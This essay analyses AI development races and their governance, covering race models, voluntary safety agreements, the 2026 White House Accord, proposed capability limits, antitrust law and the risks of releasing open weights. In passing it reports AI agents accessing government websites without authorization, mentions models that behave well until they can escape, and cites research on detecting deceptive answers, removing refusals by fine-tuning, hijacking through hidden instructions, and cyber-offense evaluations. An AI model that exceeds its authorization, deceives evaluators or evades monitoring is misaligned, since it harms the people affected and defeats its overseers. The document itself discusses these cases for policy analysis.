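With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it at 0.4 and get 0.4 instead of 0.3. The leader therefore stays at 0.4 to avoid being overtaken, and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster when it wins.

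Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share very large profits. A team that expects a share of its rival's winnings has less reason to mind losing.

### More teams, thinner leads

The number of teams matters because it affects *d*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*. If *n* teams land at random on a line of length *m*, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps, including one at each end. All the gaps have the same average length, and one of them is the gap between the top two teams, so:

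average lead = *m* ÷ (*n* + 1)

A larger *m* means skill matters more compared with skipping precautions. The table uses their formulas with *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.5. The inputs are invented, so only the comparisons are informative.

| Teams | Average lead | Risk if all capabilities are public | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if no team knows any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
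| 3 | 0.25 | 53% | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% | 72% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% | 83% | 80% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because they can't tell whether the race is close and so gain less on average from cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were in this position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

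A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, so adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. If *m* is 5 instead of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

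In the public version, only the gap between first and second place affects the winner's safety, so the effect of a merger depends on which labs merge. If three labs have capabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and eighty more are below 0.5, closing all eighty would change nothing. If the top two merged, the lead would double from 0.05 to 0.10. But if the second and third merged into a stronger lab, it would be closer to the leader and the race would become more dangerous. The number of developers on OpenRouter, 85, is therefore a poor guide to how hard the leaders are racing.

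### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. With a lead of *L* in the score, a state's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k* × *L*))

The parameter *k* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *k* is 1, and 88% if *k* is 10. When *k* is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so the state stays careful. As *k* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model with public capabilities.

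Whether openness helps also depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals can relax if they learn that they are far apart, but they cut corners if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. They also found that each state takes fewer precautions if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions.

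Their historical examples fit the model fairly well, though they chose those examples to illustrate it. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important work on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. As success looked more certain, American scientists hid their results and moved faster. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts convinced the US that it was far behind in long-range missiles, so it built them in a hurry. By 1961 the US had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

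A lead in frontier AI doesn't look very decisive so far, since the top developers keep overtaking one another. But a lab has more reason to hurry if it expects AI-assisted research to soon give one developer a permanent lead.

### What happens when companies choose how fast to go

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt a company just as much if it had dropped out.

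The number of companies also determines whether extra resources help. More compute per company always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it also makes a disaster less likely, because they spend enough of the extra compute on safety. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests in UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

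*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The labs in its model are trying to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gets all the commercial benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger.

| Labs | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
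| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 75% figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The table therefore isn't a forecast, and it's hard to imagine any company cutting its research to 0.06% of its compute. The direction of the result is more believable, but Gan assumes that the total danger doesn't depend on how many labs share it. If each extra lab adds danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case he calculated.

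In this model, the common rule helps far more than going from three labs to two. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a convincing commitment by one company would lead others to slow down. Gan finds that rivals may even speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

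### Two companies can be enough

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how a race between only two companies can end in disaster. Each can stop at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built. As the technology advances, each company reaches a point where it would rather stop, but only if the other does too.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a company can stop first knowing that its rival will notice and follow. If the news arrives late, the company that stopped falls behind while it waits, so both may keep going until disaster. Both may also keep going if neither trusts the other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh found that when this trust is low enough, every possible outcome between two rational companies is a race to disaster.

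Faster detection can also make things worse before it makes them better, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Real labs can see each other's releases but not most of each other's training runs.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. That would still be a problem with two leading labs instead of three, although each would have only one rival to check.

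### Where the models fit badly

Safety can help a company win business. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose customers' trust makes up for half the ground a team loses in the race by taking precautions, so its score is *c* − 0.5*s*. The second team must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader in the earlier example can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. But customers reward only the safety they can see. They would notice an agent that deletes files, but perhaps not one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

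A follower may also prefer copying to racing. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait and learn from a rival's experience. Early release is more likely when companies use similar technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, similarly found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology until it catches up. Open-weight developers, who trail the leaders by some months, often seem more like these followers than like teams trying to win a single race. They probably add less pressure than another lab at the frontier would, though the leaders know that any advantage will be short-lived.

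People who fall behind may not stay as calm as these laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe moves brought faster progress but increased the player's own risk. The experimenters tested three versions with different maximum risks and found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe moves. The finding is exploratory, and players endangered only themselves. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a lab in third place would give up.

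### Would one Western project be safer?

The simplest way to end a race between American labs would be to merge them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, concludes that such a merger is "probably net bad", though Forethought calls its analysis rough and the conclusion very uncertain.

A single project would have no Western competitor, but that might reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. In Gan's model, a common rule for three labs slows them as much as a merger would. Competition also has some benefits, because rivals look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

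The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling American compute might lengthen the US lead, which would give the project more time to pause when AI became dangerous. Together, the five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If training efficiency triples every year, 3.5 times the compute would give a lead of about 14 months under the formula in Pilz, Heim and Brown's framework. Followers have done much better than that formula predicts, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

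China might also merge its developers. If its largest developer had a quarter of the country's compute, a merger of them all would have four times as much as that developer, which would cancel the American gain. Forethought adds that a single US project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and could provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would also find pausing politically harder, however long its lead.

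Security matters because a stolen model can wipe out a lead. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Suppose separate labs have a 12-month lead and a 50% chance that China steals their best model, leaving an average lead of 6 months. If merging extended the lead to 18 months, the average would improve only if the chance of theft stayed below two-thirds. Forethought can't say whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall, but it thinks theft by less capable groups would become less likely.

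Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power and bring benefits too small to make up for that. Forethought would view a merger more favorably if a single company could protect its models but several couldn't, if regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or if China had too few chips to respond. The last condition is the most plausible because China is short of compute. But its developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, so it would be risky to assume China couldn't respond.

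### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the clearest case of a company citing competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with more flexible responses, according to Semafor.

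Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles the reasoning in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can be only as careful as its closest rival allows. But a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could give the same explanation. The new policy also has sections on regular risk reports and external review, so Anthropic didn't simply weaken its policy.

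OpenAI had allowed for a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Competition has also affected when companies release models. After DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In September 2026, three anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may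 have been another motive. A week before the Reuters report, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The sources described a company under pressure, but they did not describe it skipping any tests, and it was still evaluating the new model's safety.

Companies have also delayed models. On September 28, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet the company's safety standard. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Customers on OpenRouter had recently spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. The delay is therefore consistent with the idea that a leader can be more careful, as is Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview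 from the public.

But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Its agents had recently accessed government websites without authorization, and company leaders were about to meet President Trump. OpenAI also gave up less than the delay suggests. The Chinese article *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the delayed model at coding and using computers for a fifth of the price. OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 earlier at the government's request, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), so that delay is not evidence about OpenAI's lead.

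These cases are weak evidence about cause. Companies choose which reasons to publish, and they are more likely to announce a delay than a shortened safety test. Investors, regulators and recent accidents often influence the same decisions that competitors do. The number of leading developers also barely changed over the two years, so there is no period with fewer rivals to compare. A lab's testing schedules before and after a rival's launch would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

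## Can developers agree on safety standards and keep them?

Leading AI developers have signed several safety agreements since 2023. All are voluntary, and only the European one is backed by large fines. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed the more ambitious step of shared limits on how capable AI may become. Such limits could slow a race directly, but companies that agreed on them privately might break competition law.

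### Why small groups find it easier

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year in profit, and a safeguard such as a month of extra testing costs each $1 billion. If only one skips the safeguard, it launches sooner and takes $2 billion of profit from the other. Each developer that skips it costs both companies an average of $1.5 billion, because an accident at either would drive customers away from AI in general.

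| A developer's choice | Its profit if the rival keeps the safeguard | Its profit if the rival skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the safeguard | $9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Skip the safeguard | $10.5 billion | $7 billion |

Both would rather make $9 billion than $7 billion, but each makes more by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does. A promise can still hold if the companies face the same choice every year. A cheat gains $1.5 billion a year until its rival finds out and drops the safeguard too, after which the cheat makes $2 billion a year less than under the agreement. Ignoring interest, cheating doesn't pay if:

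years undetected × 1.5 < years of retaliation × 2

If a company secretly drops an agreed safeguard and is caught after one year, retaliation by a second company wipes out its gain within nine months. If it is caught after three years, this takes more than two years, and a company that expects to win the race before then has little reason to keep its word. The retaliation also makes everyone less safe, because the second company retaliates by dropping its own safeguard. A fine would punish the cheating company without reducing safety further.

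Three companies form three pairs of rivals that can watch each other, while thirty companies form 435. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping a safety agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three companies and 21% with thirty.

One strong outsider can undo even a small agreement. If a third developer skips the safeguard and takes $2 billion from each member, the members make $5.5 billion each. They would make the same if all three developers skipped it, so they no longer gain anything from the agreement.

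A weak developer outside the agreement takes few customers from its members but can still undermine some of their safeguards. Filters that stop a model from writing cyberattacks are much less useful once people can download an equally capable model without them. Controls that keep a lab's own agents from breaking out of a test prevent accidents at that lab whatever other developers do. An agreement among a few companies should therefore work better against accidents than against misuse.

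### Who has signed what

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and develop common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show some other way that it meets them. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

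| Agreement | Main companies inside | Notable companies outside | Penalty for breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum (membership in 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI and all Chinese developers | No legal penalty |
| EU code of practice (signers in August 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Meta, xAI for two chapters, and the leading Chinese developers | None in the code, but fines under the AI Act |
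| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers | No legal penalty |

Some Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and two more Chinese developers signed later. The signers promised to publish a safety policy and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. By late 2025, METR's list of published policies covered twelve companies, none of them Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

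The AI Act covers Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, whether or not they signed the code. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act would be harder to enforce against a developer with no European office or sales.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.

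The companies largely wrote the Accord themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea at a state dinner for China's president, according to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it. Meta, which had turned down Europe's code, thus produced an American alternative without penalties. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the Accord, but neither company signed it.

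According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that develop frontier models. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems.

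*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force Trump set up to oversee AI told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But the Accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment for the boards is looser: their committees "will aim" to meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

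These commitments set common deadlines more than a common standard. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, but for now six companies could each meet the January deadline with different internal rules. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies must hire an auditor by a certain date but have no deadline for finishing an audit. Auditors may also hesitate to criticize a company that chooses and pays them.

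Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the labs' recent hacking incidents. The companies were also already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before. Still, the Accord gives six rivals the same public dates, so a company that hasn't hired an auditor in January will stand out. The Accord also focuses on each company's own models, so outsiders can undermine it less easily than they could an agreement on misuse.

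The threat of a law could make the companies take their promises more seriously, and the Accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump has made that threat less credible. In May he called off a signing event for an earlier version of his order on AI testing because he feared the order would get in the way of the American lead, Fortune (2026) reported. On the day of the Accord he said he would never stifle AI's growth.

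The Accord is poorly suited to open-weight models because a developer can't monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models haven't signed it. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because the US was ahead.

### Limits on the pace

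The Accord would check how developers build stronger models without limiting how strong the models get. More than a thousand AI company employees asked for a way to do that in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers worried about competitive pressure as AI began to speed up AI research.

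The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to pause. Developing these tools first makes sense, because companies can't keep to a limit that nobody knows how to measure.

Pachocki suggested a measure in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

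perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on November 30. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They argued that cautious labs need shared rules so they aren't left behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI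 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the chance to work on shared measures but described three problems with basing a limit on loss.

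Loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

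Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

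Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make cheating harder, but it would give the labs more to argue about. Outsiders would need to run the tests. Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so labs can't compare results if they test their models on different private documents.

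The exchange does show an advantage of having few parties. Within two weeks, two rivals had published data that labs rarely share and had begun arguing about the details of a limit. But an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. If the two companies stopped at a limit for a year, an open-weight developer four to ten months behind could pass it before the year ended. Developers that are behind learn from the leaders, so they would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

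### What competition law allows

An agreement to wait is legally much riskier than an agreement to share safety information. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as competitors agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

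Safety has been a poor defense in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI pact might fare better if it covered only dangerous models and companies still competed on everything else, but its legality would be uncertain.

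The European Commission has allowed some agreements between companies to limit their products and punished others. In 1999 it let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers and the environment gained more than they lost. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI standard could have the same effect if companies treated its minimum requirements as a limit on what any of them would do.

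Telling a rival about a new way around a model's filters carries much less antitrust risk, provided that the companies don't also discuss prices, customers or launch dates. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in 2015, let the exemption lapse briefly in 2025, and then renewed it for a short time. The exemption was written for cybersecurity, so it probably wouldn't cover a warning that a model had learned to deceive its evaluators.

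Two other US laws could help. One reduces the antitrust damages that companies face for joint research and standard-setting if they notify the government. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the 2020 pandemic. Congress wrote neither law with a limit on AI capability in mind, and to use the Defense Production Act for one, officials would have to decide that national defense required it.

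FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so his agency is unlikely to sue companies for carrying out the Accord. But state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the European Commission still could, and a later FTC chairman could disagree with him.

This may help explain the form of Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan describes it as one that labs could adopt "individually", each committing to the same published limits. Companies that act separately face less legal risk than companies that sign a pact, though courts can infer an agreement from private discussions. Acting separately also makes the promise easier to abandon, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment to pause. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would solve both problems, because companies would have to comply and wouldn't need an agreement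 with each other.

### Do standards protect the companies that wrote them?

Large companies can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than small ones. If a safety team, an audit and the paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of the $30 billion annualized revenue Anthropic reached in the spring, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence that this can affect competition. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when enforcement began in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, but they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

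Compliance costs probably matter less for frontier models, because the cost of compute already keeps most companies out. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI products would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. That could hurt a small company selling hospital software, but it would add less than 2% to the roughly $21 million cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier developers face different and probably more expensive duties, but their training runs also cost far more than $21 million.

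Lawmakers have also tried to spare small firms. The EU's systemic-risk duties normally start at 10²⁵ calculations used in training. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, starts at 10²⁶, or about $210 million of rented compute, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds protect most start-ups, but both laws miss capable models that were cheap to train, such as Kimi K2.5. Raising a threshold makes it easier for new firms to enter but also leaves more strong models outside the rules.

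Newcomers may have more trouble following rules that aren't public. The government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release was still confidential on September 9, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a letter from advocacy groups, asked Trump to publish it. Labs that work with the government learn what officials expect, but new developers have to guess. A shortage of auditors could be another bottleneck, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model and six rich companies are now hiring them at the same time.

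Companies on the other side of the argument have organized too. Four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft led 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, in a letter defending open-weight models. They warned that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and leave a few providers in control of important technology. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open weights, but it wanted a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale". The signatories had defended distillation as an ordinary technique.

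Unlike an audit requirement, a limit on capability would let followers catch up while the leaders waited at the limit, giving customers more models of similar quality to choose from. Leaders therefore have a commercial reason to prefer audits to limits, which makes OpenAI's proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect its position. But limits could still protect the leaders if only a few large labs could afford to prove that they had enough safeguards to pass the next one, because everyone else would have to stop there.

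## Does releasing weights make the world safer or more dangerous?

So far, open-weight models seem to have added only modestly to the harm people can do, and they have clearly benefited businesses and researchers. A model that is very good at cyberattacks or biology could change that balance, because nobody can take it back after its weights are released. Defenders can repair a lot of software in the months before people can download such a model, but they can't develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

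### What release changes

The developer of a closed model handles every request to it, so the developer can filter dangerous questions, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone gets around it, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

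Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights. But anyone with the weights can change them, and a little more training often removes the refusals. CAISI (2026) warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists prompts designed to trick it.

Users can fix flaws in an open-weight model by retraining it. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors. A hospital can also run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer cannot change or discontinue the hospital's copy.

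Some safety research is possible only with the weights. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 during honest and deceptive answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The deceptions were staged, so the method may miss subtler ones. But outsiders couldn't have tried it on Claude or ChatGPT, because they can't access those models' internal activity.

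Researchers are also looking for safeguards that are hard to remove once a model's weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models given safeguards after training, and filtering didn't hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, and a frontier model might work out much of what it had never read. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because texts on hacking are hard to separate from texts on ordinary programming.

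### Marginal risk

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if a library book explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

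Estimating the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights requires testing the model and finding out how much harm attackers can already do with search engines, older models and ordinary hacking tools, how well existing defenses work, and how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors reviewed the research in 2024 and found too little evidence to estimate this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

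Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would let attackers cause $5 billion more damage a year and help defenders prevent $2 billion, so its marginal risk is $3 billion a year. If another developer was going to publish an equally capable model four months later anyway, the first release adds only four months of that harm, or $1 billion.

Any developer in a close race can make that last argument, and it is less reassuring when they all do. Each published model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If ten successive releases each raise the damage by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%.

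### How dangerous are the Chinese models?

CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. According to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and scams, while similar American models refused almost all of them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and helped develop cyberattacks. But CAISI found it potentially better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email take over a user's agent.

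Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One had 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The other was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

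| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, had averaged 11 steps. A second evaluator, Irregular, also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long sessions, as reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But when Irregular had Kimi K3 look for new flaws, the model didn't get as far as a proven attack.

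The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company. It had no active defenders, it was built with a route for an attacker to follow, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave each model initial access. But AISI estimated that one run cost only $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested. A criminal with a one-in-ten chance of success could afford to keep trying, although each failure against a real company could alert its staff.

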